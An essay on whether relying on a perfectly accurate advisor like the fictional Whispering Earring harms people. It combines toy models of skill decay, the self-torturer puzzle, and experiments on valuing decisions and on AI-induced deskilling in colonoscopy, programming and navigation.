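Once the advisor takes these drawbacks into account, it is hard to see how following its advice could harm anyone on a preference-satisfaction account. If reliance is bad for the advisee by her own preferences, an accurate advisor will tell her so. If she listens, she avoids the harm, and if she doesn't, the harm comes from ignoring the advice. Reliance might instead be bad for her only by some other standard, such as the view that competence is good for people whether or not they want it. An advisor that goes by her preferences then has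 no reason to warn her, but on a preference-satisfaction account she has not been harmed.

An objective-list theorist can say that the second woman has been harmed, but he faces a version of the same puzzle, because by his standard the advice she followed was inaccurate. An advisor that tracked everything on his list, including achievement, would have told her to work things out alone whenever that was worth more than a better result. Whatever the right standard of wellbeing is, an advisor that never errs by that standard will warn people against relying on it when doing so would make them worse off.

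The earring does warn people, so its wearers seem to belong to the first group. One anonymous commenter under Scott Alexander's post suggests why. A person's goal may include doing the thinking herself. If she wants to solve a sudoku, a voice that reads out the numbers does not give her what she wants. On this reading, the earring serves lesser goals, such as a completed grid, and its first suggestion is a warning about that. But if she still wants to solve puzzles herself, the voice is as unwelcome at the hundredth puzzle as at the first, so the earring would be wrong again and again. The warning and every later suggestion can all be right only if something changes after she ignores the warning.

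*Contra the usual interpretation of the Whispering Earring* explains the warning as something like informed consent. The earring knows that many people would regard what it will do to them as a kind of death, so it tells them to remove it unless they accept that. The essay concedes that this would not satisfy a modern hospital, and it also raises the less flattering possibility that the earring is only meeting a minimum obligation. Either explanation fits badly with the essay's view that the wearer loses nothing, because the earring tells her that she would be better off without it, not just that she might be. One could reply that the wearers have a mistaken idea of death and that the earring is deferring to it. But then they would not be better off without the earring, and its warning would be false.

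### What the records leave out

The Book of Dark Waves records no wearer who disobeyed the earring without regretting it, yet everyone who kept it on had disobeyed its advice to take it off. Taken literally, the records imply that every long-term wearer regretted keeping the earring, although none regretted following its later advice. These claims are consistent, since a man can regret having emigrated at twenty and still think he made good decisions in his new country. But the story mentions no such regret, and it would be odd if 274 rich and much-loved people had all felt it without anyone remarking on it.

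The chroniclers may not have counted the first suggestion, since a person becomes a wearer by refusing it. Or they may never have asked wearers whether they regretted refusing it, in which case they would also have no recorded case of someone who didn't. Or perhaps the wearers lost the ability to regret it. To regret keeping the earring, a wearer has to imagine the life she would have had without it, and by the end she may not have enough of her neocortex left to do that.

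The records also lack the comparison needed to test the warning, between people who ignored it and similar people who obeyed it. Long-term wearers did abnormally well, but the story never describes how people fared if they obeyed and took the earring off at once. We also know little about those who stopped wearing it later. Kadmi took testimony from living wearers before getting the earring from the High Priest of Joy, so presumably none of them still had it on, but Alexander reports only that they confirmed the earring's first suggestion.

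### A warning that is true only at first

A small model with invented numbers shows how the warning could be true when the wearer hears it and false soon afterwards. In each period of her life, she either follows advice, which yields 1, or decides alone, which yields her current skill *s* plus 0.3 for the value she places on deciding for herself. Her skill starts at 0.8, falls by 10% with each advised period, and never recovers. Her preferences don't change, and all the values are by her own standards.

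| Advised periods so far | Skill | Next period alone | Next period with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.02 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.648 | 0.948 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.883 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.279 | 0.579 | 1 |

At the start she does better alone, so an accurate advisor would tell her to take it off. After one advised period she still does better alone, but only slightly. After two, each suggestion is better than her own idea, even after subtracting what she loses by not deciding. This remains true because deciding alone now yields 0.948, and that figure will only fall if she keeps taking advice. Yet she gets 10 over ten advised periods, and she would have got 11 by deciding alone throughout.

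With these numbers, the earring should give its warning twice. If her skill fell by more than 12.5% per period, the warning would be true only once, which would explain why the earring never repeats it.

In the model, as in the puzzle, the harm comes from ignoring a warning. But the wearer ignores it by following the earring's advice on particular decisions. Suppose the earring tells her to take it off and, when she doesn't, tells her to become a soldier. This is a better idea than any she has thought of, but by accepting it instead of thinking further, she loses some of the skill that made the warning true.

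An early commenter under Alexander's post could not see how anyone could accept every suggestion except the first, which is to take the earring off. A new wearer has an excuse, because she has not yet seen the earring get anything right. After forty good suggestions, she has strong evidence that the first was right too. In the model, though, by the time she has this evidence, it shows that she should have taken the earring off at the start but should now keep it on.

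She could also ask the earring whether she would be better off without it now. It would presumably answer, since it answered Kadmi's questions for two hours. But she can't infer anything from its never volunteering the warning again, because it stays silent whether or not the warning is still true.

### An advisor that disappears

Now suppose she places no value on deciding for herself. Advice yields 1 and deciding alone yields only her skill, so she gains 0.2 in each advised period. When the advisor disappears after ten periods, she has gained 2, but her skill has fallen to about 0.28. She now gets about 0.52 less in each period than she would have with her old skill, so after four periods alone she has lost slightly more than the 2 she gained.

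Whether she should have listened to the earring's warning therefore depends on how long she lives without it. If she dies at the end of the tenth period, she is ahead by 2. If she is young and someone is about to lock the earring in a vault, an accurate earring should tell her at the start to leave it alone.

Longer reliance makes life after the advisor worse, but it can also leave her further ahead overall. After thirty advised periods her skill is almost gone, and she loses about 0.77 in each period without the advisor. But she has already gained 6, so it takes eight such periods for the losses to exceed the gain. A woman who loses the earring near the end of her life might have a few miserable years and still have been right to wear it.

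If the advisor never fails and never disappears, she doesn't suffer this loss, because she never needs the skill she lacks. The objection that reliance is dangerous because it makes us helpless is therefore a worry about the advisor's absence, and an advisor who is always right may not always be there. Only someone who thinks skill is good in itself, or who wants it for its own sake, can say that a wearer who keeps the earring until she dies has lost anything by losing her skill.

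*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person who relies on AI more when assisted work appears to go better than independent work, and whose skill grows with practice and decays when she delegates. She can do better at first but end up doing worse than if she had never had the AI. Making the AI more capable can widen the range of starting points from which people end up with little skill, because delegating looks good for longer. The person in the model goes by visible results, and nobody tells her that she is losing skill. An advisor that was right about reliance as well as about each task could tell her.

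*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) treats a worker's skill as something a firm invests in. In its model, a worker who is less skilled than the AI learns most when she engages fully with the task. Even then, the share of the skill gap she can close in one period is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the chance that the AI works. This share is highest when the AI works half the time and falls to zero when it always works, because she then gets no practice in doing without it. This is an assumption of the model, and it does not hold for all advisors. Good teachers can be right every time and still make their pupils practise, so it is possible to learn from a perfectly accurate advisor.

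#### If she can relearn

The calculations so far assume that lost skill never comes back, which is probably too pessimistic. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) models people as always able to recover their skill by working unaided, but notes that relearning may become harder in some domains after long disuse.

Suppose she regains a fixed share of her lost skill in each period without the advisor. If the advisor disappears after ten periods, her total later loss is about 0.52 divided by that share. If the share is more than about 26%, the total stays below 2, and relying on the advisor was worth it however long she lives afterwards.

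Relearning has the opposite effect on the woman who values deciding at 0.3 and can make the warning true again. Suppose she recovers half of her lost skill in each period without the earring. If she takes it off after two advised periods, she gets 0.948, then 1.024, then 1.062, and by the third period she is ahead of where she would have been with advice. If she takes it off after ten advised periods, she needs eleven periods without it to come out ahead. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) describes this as a switching cost that people face when they leave AI rather than when they adopt it, and that grows the longer they have used it.

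An accurate advisor that looked ahead would keep repeating its warning to people who could relearn and would live long enough to benefit. Either the earring's wearers can't relearn, which would fit the state of their brains, or the earring has stopped giving them a warning that is still true.

### Steps that are each worth taking

In the model, an advisor can catch the harm at the first step, because 1 is less than 1.1. But no step looks bad to the self-torturer described in Quinn (1990), *The puzzle of the self-torturer*. He is paid to turn up an electric current bit by bit. In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011), his device has settings from 0 to 1000. He earns $10,000 for each step up and may never go back down. He prefers each setting to the one below it, but he would much rather be at 0 with nothing than at 1000 with ten million dollars.

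An advisor that compared only neighbouring settings would tell him at every setting to turn the dial up, all the way to 1000. By his own preferences it would be right every time, and it would never warn him. An advisor that looked ahead might advise him differently, because whether he should move to setting 1 depends on what he would do next. He should move if he would stop there, but not if he would carry on every week until he reached 1000.

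Quinn thought that the self-torturer should pick a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. But when he reaches this point he will prefer going one step further, and nothing prevents him. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, accepts for the sake of argument that every advance would satisfy the man's preferences better than staying put, and argues that in some instances he still ought not to advance. The earring only ever whispers that something would be *better*, so if Portmore's argument holds, the earring could be right each time and the wearer could still have good reason to refuse.

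Loss of skill is less puzzling than the self-torturer's case. He cannot feel the difference between settings 500 and 501, so it is unclear whether that step hurts him at all. A small loss of skill is a loss even if nobody notices it, and an advisor can add up a thousand such losses and warn the woman it advises about the total. The self-torturer is a better comparison if she wants, in a general way, to run her own life, since no single decision about breakfast determines whether she does.

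### Rules for limited use

Some of Alexander's first readers thought they could wear the earring safely if they set limits beforehand. The commenter gjm11 proposed wearing it for a day or two each week and obeying it on those days. If it ever recommended something without a plausible rationale, gjm11 would take it off immediately and leave it off for a month.

gjm11 also wondered whether, given this policy, the earring would still begin with its warning, and promised to obey if it did. This was a clever question. "Better for you if you take me off" compares taking the earring off with whatever the wearer would otherwise do. It may be true for someone who would keep it on until the clicks began, and false for someone who would wear it only on Tuesdays. So a person could settle on a rule, put the earring on, and learn from its first words whether the rule was safe. Every wearer in the records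 heard the warning. Perhaps none of them had a rule, or perhaps they had rules that they would not have kept.

The model gives a reason to be careful about following advice only part of the time. If the woman who places no value on deciding follows advice in one period out of every seven, and we again assume that lost skill never returns, she gets about 38 over seventy periods. She would have got 56 by always deciding alone and 70 by always following advice. She does worse than under either alternative because each advised period reduces her skill, and she then decides alone with the reduced skill for the next six. If she recovers half of her lost skill in each period alone, she eventually gets about 5.64 for every seven periods, which is slightly more than the 5.6 she would get by always deciding alone but far less than the 7 she would get from constant advice.

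These results depend on treating all decisions alike, which people who use advice sparingly would not do. A woman who consults the earring only about her taxes loses some skill at taxes, and she probably doesn't mind. gjm11's demand for a rationale also helps preserve skill. Someone who looks for the reason behind each suggestion still exercises her judgement, so she may lose little skill and could even gain some. But she will reject some of the best advice, because she often can't see the point of suggestions she would never have thought of.

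Another early reader, Douglas Scheinberg, compared the earring to a video game walkthrough. He could imagine wanting to *ask* it what to do in some situations, but not wanting it to tell him everything all the time. The wearer would then choose what to get advice about, whereas the earring in the story gives advice without being asked.

A commenter on the *Contra* essay, who struggles with depression and attention deficit disorder, would commit in advance to wearing the earring until he reached a very modest level of financial stability, and then take it off and start living his own life. This makes sense if the gains last, as savings do, though the model leaves savings out. But when he reaches his goal, he may well be better off going a little further, like the self-torturer at his chosen setting. If he asks the earring, it will tell him so, and he would have to ignore advice he knows is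 correct to keep his rule.

*A market of whispering earrings* advises trusting only an earring that makes you more powerful when you take it off and that eagerly lets you throw it out of the window. Alexander's earring meets the second condition, since it begins by suggesting that the wearer take it off. It seems to fail the first, because its wearers' brains waste away. A wearer can check by taking it off for a month and seeing how well she makes decisions, provided she does so while she can still judge them.

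## Experiments on whether people want to decide for themselves

On a preference-satisfaction account, relying on an advisor harms a person only to the extent that she cares about deciding for herself. The woman with two job offers lost 8 points out of 100 by letting the advisor choose, but that number was only an illustration. Economists have tried to measure how much people care by letting them earn more if they give up a decision and counting how many keep it anyway. Psychologists have asked people what they think of experts who tell them what to do and experts who let them choose. The results seem to conflict, because people give up money to keep decisions but also think less of experts who leave decisions to them.

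### What people will pay to decide

People may refuse to hand over a decision because they expect to make it better than anyone else would. To measure how much people value deciding in itself, experimenters have to separate that expectation from the wish to decide.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured how much people value the right to choose by comparing decisions with lotteries. One participant could choose a project herself or leave the choice to a partner. She stated the minimum effort the partner would have to put in before she would hand over the choice, and more effort made success more likely. At exactly that minimum, keeping the choice and giving it up must have been equally attractive to her. She also put a cash value on two lotteries that had the same prizes and odds as those two situations but gave her nothing to decide. If she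 valued the lottery that matched giving up the choice at 12 and the one that matched keeping it at 10, the right to choose must have been worth 2 to her, because she had treated the two situations as equally good. By this measure, most participants valued the right to choose.

Experimenters in France and Japan later found the same thing, and traced it to a wish to rely on oneself, not to a wish for power or independence. This makes the finding more relevant to the earring, because a wearer who listened to it would lose her self-reliance but not her power over other people.

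In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), each participant previewed some logic questions that she would have to answer and others that a partner would have to answer, and estimated the chance of a correct answer to each. She then made a series of choices between a bet that paid $20 if she got a particular question right and a bet that paid $20 if her partner got a particular question right. If participants had cared only about money, their estimates would have led them to bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. They actually did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of her expected earnings from the bets to bet on herself.

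A working paper of the same name by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) gives more detail, with slightly different percentages. The average premium was between $0.62 and $1.19, so a participant with an average premium would still bet on herself if she thought her partner was three to six percentage points more likely to be right. But premiums varied a lot. The most common premium was zero, more than a quarter of participants had a positive one, and some would pay to *avoid* depending on themselves. We would expect this variation if the harm of relying on an advisor differs from person to person, as a preference account implies.

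Participants bet on themselves more often than people with accurate beliefs would have, and overconfidence explained about two thirds of these extra bets. On the informed-preference account, that part should not count. The remaining third could survive full information, but even that may not reflect a wish to make decisions, because participants answered their own quiz questions whichever bet they chose. They paid to have their earnings depend on their own answers.

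If the woman with the job offers valued choosing for herself in the same proportion, she would lose between 4.4 and 8.3 points by accepting a job worth 55 from the advisor. She would end up with between 46.7 and 50.6, compared with 50 if she made her own choice, so taking the advice could leave her better or worse off. If the advisor's job were worth 70, she would end up with at least 59. But a percentage measured on $20 bets may not apply to careers, and Enoch's reasons for choosing one's own partner but not one's own pension suggest that the percentage should be higher for some decisions than for others.

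Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, offered people advisors of known accuracy. The 50 participants whose results they analysed had to pick the better of two coloured shapes, with £10 at stake each time. The instructions told them to look for any rules there might be, but nothing about the shapes made one better than the other, so participants were right half the time. After 120 rounds, they could hand each choice to an algorithm. The screen showed the algorithm's success rate, which ranged from 0% to 100%, and its fee, which participants paid only if it was right. An algorithm that was right 90% of the time and charged £1 would earn a participant about £8 a round on average, compared with £5 from guessing.

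Delegating was the more profitable option in half of the rounds, but participants delegated in only 29%. They kept about 47% of the choices they should have delegated, and delegated only 5% of those they should have kept. This cost them about 70 pence a round on average. They behaved the same way when they could only lose money, though one might have expected them to want someone else to blame.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also asked participants how accurate they thought they were, and concluded that overconfidence did not explain the results. The researchers think that participants knew they were giving up money by deciding for themselves. If so, participants still wanted to decide when they had at least some of the information that an informed-preference theorist would want them to have. But it is hard to see what was valuable about these decisions, since choosing between coloured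 shapes does not help a person direct her own life. Some participants may have chosen for themselves just to avoid boredom, because whenever they delegated they had to watch a message saying that the advisor was choosing.

In other studies, a small part in the decision seems to have been enough. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* describes work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in which participants were unwilling to use an algorithm that predicted far better than they could unless they could slightly influence its prediction. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* reports a study in which retirees chose between two retirement plans. One offered an average return and a caring advisor who consulted them, and the other offered an above-average return and no special consultation. Sixty-two percent chose the plan with consultation.

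If people generally feel this way, an advisor could satisfy them by leaving them a small choice. The earring could recommend porridge and let the wearer decide whether to add honey. If the wearer is content with this, a preference theorist should be too. Enoch would be less satisfied, because the wearer would still have very little say in what she has for breakfast.

All these prices are for single choices, made in a study that ended the same day or in answer to a question about a retirement plan. People might put a far higher price on giving up all their decisions than the separate prices add up to, since someone who would gladly hand over any one decision may still want to run her life as a whole. The price could also be lower than that total, if people stop caring about deciding once they are used to the advisor. Nobody has run an experiment in which people could have a perfect advisor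 for life.

### When people would rather be told

*Decisional autonomy undermines advisees’ judgments of experts in medicine and in life* (Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig, 2020) reports six experiments with 3,867 participants. In the first, 196 people imagined having to choose between two medical procedures with different risks. They asked their doctor what to do, and she either recommended one of the procedures or said that the choice was theirs. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the doctor who made a recommendation as more helpful (4.58 versus 4.04) and more competent (5.08 versus 4.68). They were also more willing to go back to her, and they thought the two doctors equally ethical.

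Later experiments ruled out some simple explanations. When participants compared the two doctors side by side, 67.5% chose the one who had made a recommendation. Participants also preferred a recommendation about retirement plans and about how to approach an important presentation at work. They preferred an advisor to recommend an option even when the scenario did not mention that they had asked for a recommendation. In another version, the advisor put in extra effort by going through similar cases and what earlier advisees had chosen. Participants appreciated this effort, but they still found such an advisor more helpful if she ended with a recommendation.

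Physicians did not predict this result. When Kassirer and colleagues asked 127 of them which approach would make a better impression on patients, their answers split about evenly.

The recommendations that Kassirer and colleagues call "paternalism" are not paternalistic on Gerald Dworkin's definition, because a patient who hears that her doctor would choose treatment A can still choose B. This also removes most of the apparent conflict with the economists' results. In the shapes experiment, people could benefit from the advisor only by giving up the decision, while in Kassirer and colleagues' studies they could hear the advice and still decide. A woman torn between two suitors may badly want her sister's opinion without wanting her sister to choose for her. The earring's wearers also get advice and still decide for themselves, for as long as they can ignore it.

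An advisor who makes no recommendation may also seem not to know the answer, though nobody could suspect this of an advisor known to be perfect. People could still find a perfect advisor unhelpful if it made no recommendation, and in the first two experiments, perceived helpfulness explained whether participants wanted to return to an advisor better than perceived competence did.

The sixth experiment used real money. Its 805 participants had to choose between two raffles, and they rated how hard the choice was before getting any advice. An expert, who was in fact fictitious, then either recommended a raffle or told them to pick whichever one they were more comfortable with. Participants could pay the expert up to 10 cents. Overall, the recommendation made no difference to what they paid or how they rated the expert. Those who found the choice hard preferred the expert who recommended a raffle.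 Those who found it easy had little or no preference for a recommendation, and in some results they preferred the expert who left the choice to them.

So people seem to want advice most when they are struggling to decide. For many people, that will be over careers and marriages, the decisions that Enoch and Raz give the strongest reasons for making oneself. But hard choices are not always important, and the choices studied here involved raffles. The result fits the earring's first stage better than its later ones, because as the earring moves from careers to breakfasts, it gives more and more advice about decisions its wearer would have found easy.

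### Accepting and refusing advice from AI

People do not always take good advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, analysed the answers of 455 people who made eight decisions about personal finance. Each decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants chose an option, read advice from an AI that was always correct, and could then change their choice.

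Some participants got advice on every decision. Others read beforehand that the AI would give advice only when it judged its input beneficial, and for two of the middle decisions they saw only the message "No advice available". In fact, the experimenters had picked these two at random. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions, and Wolczynski and colleagues counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

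| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| The 115 who rated their own financial skill highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall in the bottom row is small enough to be chance, but the two groups probably did respond differently to the silences. Wolczynski and colleagues think confident people find it tiring to keep weighing someone else's recommendation against their own opinion. When the AI advised on everything, confident participants became less willing to accept its advice as the experiment went on, even though it never made a mistake.

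An advisor that wants a confident person to listen to its advice about her marriage might therefore do well not to advise her about her breakfast. By Cholbi's standard, this silence would be paternalistic if the advisor used it to manage what she does for her own good and she hadn't agreed to it.

Refusing the AI's advice was not always a mistake. In the last two decisions, if a participant had already picked one of the two good options, the AI recommended the other, so she gained nothing by switching. Participants also never learned that the AI was always right, so the experiment does not show how people would treat an advisor they knew to be perfect. The participants who picked shapes knew how accurate their advisors were, but only about shapes. Philosophers would most like to see a test of the case of B, the happily engaged woman who could do slightly better with another man. That test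 would need an advisor that she fully trusted on a question that mattered to her.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated what an advisor recommends from the reasons it gives. The 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three chatbots. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare for a presentation at work. If a participant cared more about other people than about achievement, one chatbot told her to go because being there would show that she cares about her friend. Another told her to go because it would be good for her reputation. The third told her to stay at home because caring for her friend over the years means not wearing herself out.

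Participants chose which chatbot they would want to ask about a similar decision. The one that gave the "right" advice for the wrong reasons got 29% of the choices, not significantly different from the 31% for the one that gave the same advice for the right reasons. The most popular, with 40%, argued from the participant's own values for the opposite decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people may seek alternatives as well as confirmation from advice.

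If that is right, these people wanted help with thinking, and an advisor that says only "Better for you if you go" would not provide that help, however accurate it was. But the experiment does not show that they preferred advice they disagreed with, because Park and colleagues inferred the "right" decision from the questionnaire. A woman who cares a lot about her friends might still have decided to stay at home that evening.

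Participants then considered new tasks, such as handling a conflict with someone close to them or screening job candidates. They said which of the three chatbots, if any, they would consult and which they would allow to act for them. They refused all three in 12% of cases when asked about consulting and in 38% when asked about letting a chatbot act. For drafting messages to friends, which they could edit before sending, they refused all three in 27% of cases. The chatbot that argued for the opposite decision was the most preferred for consulting, but it lost that lead when participants chose which chatbot could act for them.

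People whose values more strongly favored one direction were more likely to refuse to consult a chatbot or to let it write a draft. People with clear priorities may see less need for help, or they may care more about speaking for themselves. Participants may have overstated their willingness to let a chatbot act, because the tasks, such as answering an apology, were imaginary.

### When choosing makes people feel worse

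Strongly wanting to make a decision does not prove that deciding is good for the person who makes it. Suppose a baby is dying and someone has to decide whether to withdraw life support. The parents want to decide and would resent the doctors deciding for them. But whichever way the parents choose, they will feel guilty for years, and much guiltier than if the doctors had decided.

A hedonist would say the doctors should decide, at least if the parents' resentment would hurt less than their guilt. On an actual-preference account, the parents' wish to decide counts even if deciding makes them miserable. An informed-preference theorist would ask whether they would still want to decide if they knew how they would feel afterwards. Some parents surely would, because they think a parent should decide and do not expect it to be bearable.

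A perfectly accurate advisor could relieve some of the parents' torment. Much of it may come from wondering whether they chose wrongly, and they would have no reason to wonder if they knew the advice was right. But they would still think of themselves as the ones who ended their child's life, unless they let somebody else decide.

People can also fail to want something that would be good for them. In the quiz experiment, the most common premium that participants placed on relying on themselves was zero. A preference theorist can say that participants who placed no premium on it lost nothing when they bet on a partner. Mill would reply that some of them ought to care more about relying on themselves, and a larger sample would not show that he was wrong.

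## Experiments on what reliance does to skill

The earring's wearers end up with atrophied brains, and the models of reliance discussed earlier assume that skills decay when people stop using them. Researchers have started to test whether relying on real aids has similar effects, studying chatbots that write code, satellite navigation, and software that spots growths in the bowel.

Three different findings in these experiments can look like a decline in skill. Suppose a woman who does her own tax return would score 60 out of 100 for accuracy, and 90 with an advisor's help. After a year with the advisor, she has to do a return alone. If she scores 60, she does far worse than she would have with help, but she has lost no skill. If she scores 50, she may have lost some skill, or she may just be out of the habit of checking things the advisor used to check, in which case she should be back at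 60 after a few returns. If she scores 60 when a year of practice would have taken her to 75, she has failed to gain skill, which nobody could discover by testing only her.

Researchers have to compare someone's unaided performance with her own earlier unaided performance to show that she has *lost* a skill. They have to compare her with similar people who learned without the aid to show that she never *acquired* it. A *withdrawal effect*, which is doing worse on the day the aid is missing, can occur in someone who has lost the skill, someone who never acquired it, or someone who still has it.

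All the aids in these studies make mistakes, and people sometimes have to work without them. The studies are therefore evidence about how reliance affects competence, but not about whether losing competence matters to someone whose aid never fails.

### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence of loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The AI was then on for some days and off for others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 that the same 19 doctors did without it in the three months afterwards. Each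 doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors clearly had the skill beforehand, so they hadn't failed to acquire it. But they were still using the AI on other days, which makes it hard to tell whether they had lost the skill or did worse only because the AI was switched off. A doctor who spends Monday waiting for a box to appear around each growth may search less carefully on Tuesday without the AI, even if she could still find the growths by searching as she used to.

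Nobody randomised the doctors to start using AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, though the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI, so a heavier workload may explain the drop. The researchers told The Hospitalist that detection fell more at centres that had started with higher rates, and took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are susceptible to the effect. It could also be chance, because a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do less well in the next three. There was no sign that the doctors found fewer advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, but these were rare in both periods.

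If the drop is real, the evidence that AI helps may overstate its benefit. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which detection was about 8 percentage points higher with AI. If the same doctors worked with and without AI in some of those trials, and got worse at working without it, part of that difference came from their decline rather than from any improvement with AI.

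Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, looked for the same effect in Norway and did not find it. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The researchers counted how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
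|---|---|---|---|
| The 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| The 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Their average was still higher in the last phase than in the first, but this gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. The three who had found polyps least often at the start did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Between the first phase and the last, six of the thirteen doctors got worse, five got better, and two stayed about the same.

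Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because they measured at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish result is closer to a withdrawal effect than a lasting loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people's eyes travelled less while they used such a system, which would fit a change in how doctors search.

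The Norwegian study may have found no loss of skill because the experienced doctors didn't rely on the AI, which never helped them find more polyps. Three less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies each in the last phase, too few to reveal a moderate loss. Pedersen and colleagues mention another null result, by Okumura and colleagues, who found that detection without AI held steady over the three years after doctors started using AI. But doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss.

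The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence that AI deskills clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. A single study is weak evidence for a general claim about doctors, and even weaker evidence for a claim about everyone who takes advice.

### Learners who never acquired it

Researchers have better evidence that people learn less when an aid does the work, because they can randomly decide who gets the aid. Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. The programmers regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, and half could ask a chatbot for help. All of them then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

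Participants who had the chatbot scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference. The gap is about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is fairly large given that the groups worked differently for only an hour. Participants with the chatbot also did not finish significantly faster. The chatbot could write complete and correct code for both tasks when asked, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain the result. In this respect, the experiment is closer than most to the case of an advisor who is always right.

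The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Participants without the chatbot typically ran into three errors while programming, compared with one for those who had it. Shen and Tamkin think that working out what had gone wrong taught people how Trio works. Kant similarly expected people to learn to walk after a few falls.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the participants and sorted those with the chatbot by how they used it.

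| How they used the chatbot | Participants | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and repair their code again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
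| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The two people who got the code first and then asked about it began much like those who delegated everything, but they had the highest scores. This fits the idea that an advisee can follow advice without losing her understanding if she spends time finding out why it was right. But the groups are tiny and participants chose their own way of working, so the result may only reflect that curious people ask more questions and also do better on quizzes.

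The experiment lasted about an hour, and none of the participants needed Trio for their jobs. They were told to finish as quickly as possible, which may have encouraged them to delegate, although according to Anthropic's summary of the study they also knew a quiz was coming. Some participants who had the chatbot said afterwards that they had been lazy and wished they had paid more attention.

Shen and Tamkin describe the result as an "erosion" of skills, but none of the participants had used Trio before, so they had no skill with it to lose. They left the experiment knowing more about Trio than when they arrived, but less than they could have.

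Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, found the same pattern in school mathematics. They gave some high school students a chatbot that supplied answers and others one that gave hints. When the students later worked without help, those who had practised with answers did worse than students who had never had a chatbot. Hints largely prevented this. The study compared students with other students, so it too concerns learning that did not happen, and it does not show whether those who fell behind would have caught up through ordinary practice.

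An advisor that is always right could give hints as easily as answers. Alexander's earring gives only answers, and by the last stage they come too fast for the wearer to ask about them.

### Navigation, memory and the brain

Researchers can now study people who have relied on satellite navigation for years. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) found that people who had used it more over their lifetimes had worse spatial memory when navigating without it, and a follow-up three years later supported this finding. Margondai and colleagues, who summarise this work, warn that such studies cannot fully rule out reverse causation. People with a poor sense of direction have more reason to buy a navigation device. The follow-up helps because it looks at change over time, but people whose memory was already getting worse might also have come to use the device more.

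Margondai and colleagues also cite research on London taxi drivers, who learn the city's streets by heart. The rear part of the hippocampus, a brain region important for spatial memory, is larger in drivers who have been navigating longer. Trainees who failed to qualify did not show this growth, so it probably results from the learning and does not just reflect who becomes a taxi driver. This is evidence that practice builds up the brain region, so it only indirectly supports the idea that disuse wears it down.

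In another experiment they describe (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions and remembered less of what they had written. They still did worse when they later had to write without the model. Weaker connectivity during a task may mean only that the task took less effort, as one would expect when a machine does much of the writing. None of these studies shows an aid causing damage like the wasted neocortexes in Alexander's story.

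### After the aid is gone

Sometimes people who lose an aid return to their earlier level of skill. Shen and Tamkin mention a study by Wu and colleagues in which AI helped people write things like performance reviews and welcoming emails, but the improvement did not carry over to later tasks they did alone. They also mention Wiles and colleagues, who gave AI to consultants without technical training and called it an "exoskeleton" because the consultants' new technical abilities lasted only as long as they had it. A person who takes off an exoskeleton is no weaker than before she put it on, though she may be disappointed, especially if she had started to think of the strength as her own.

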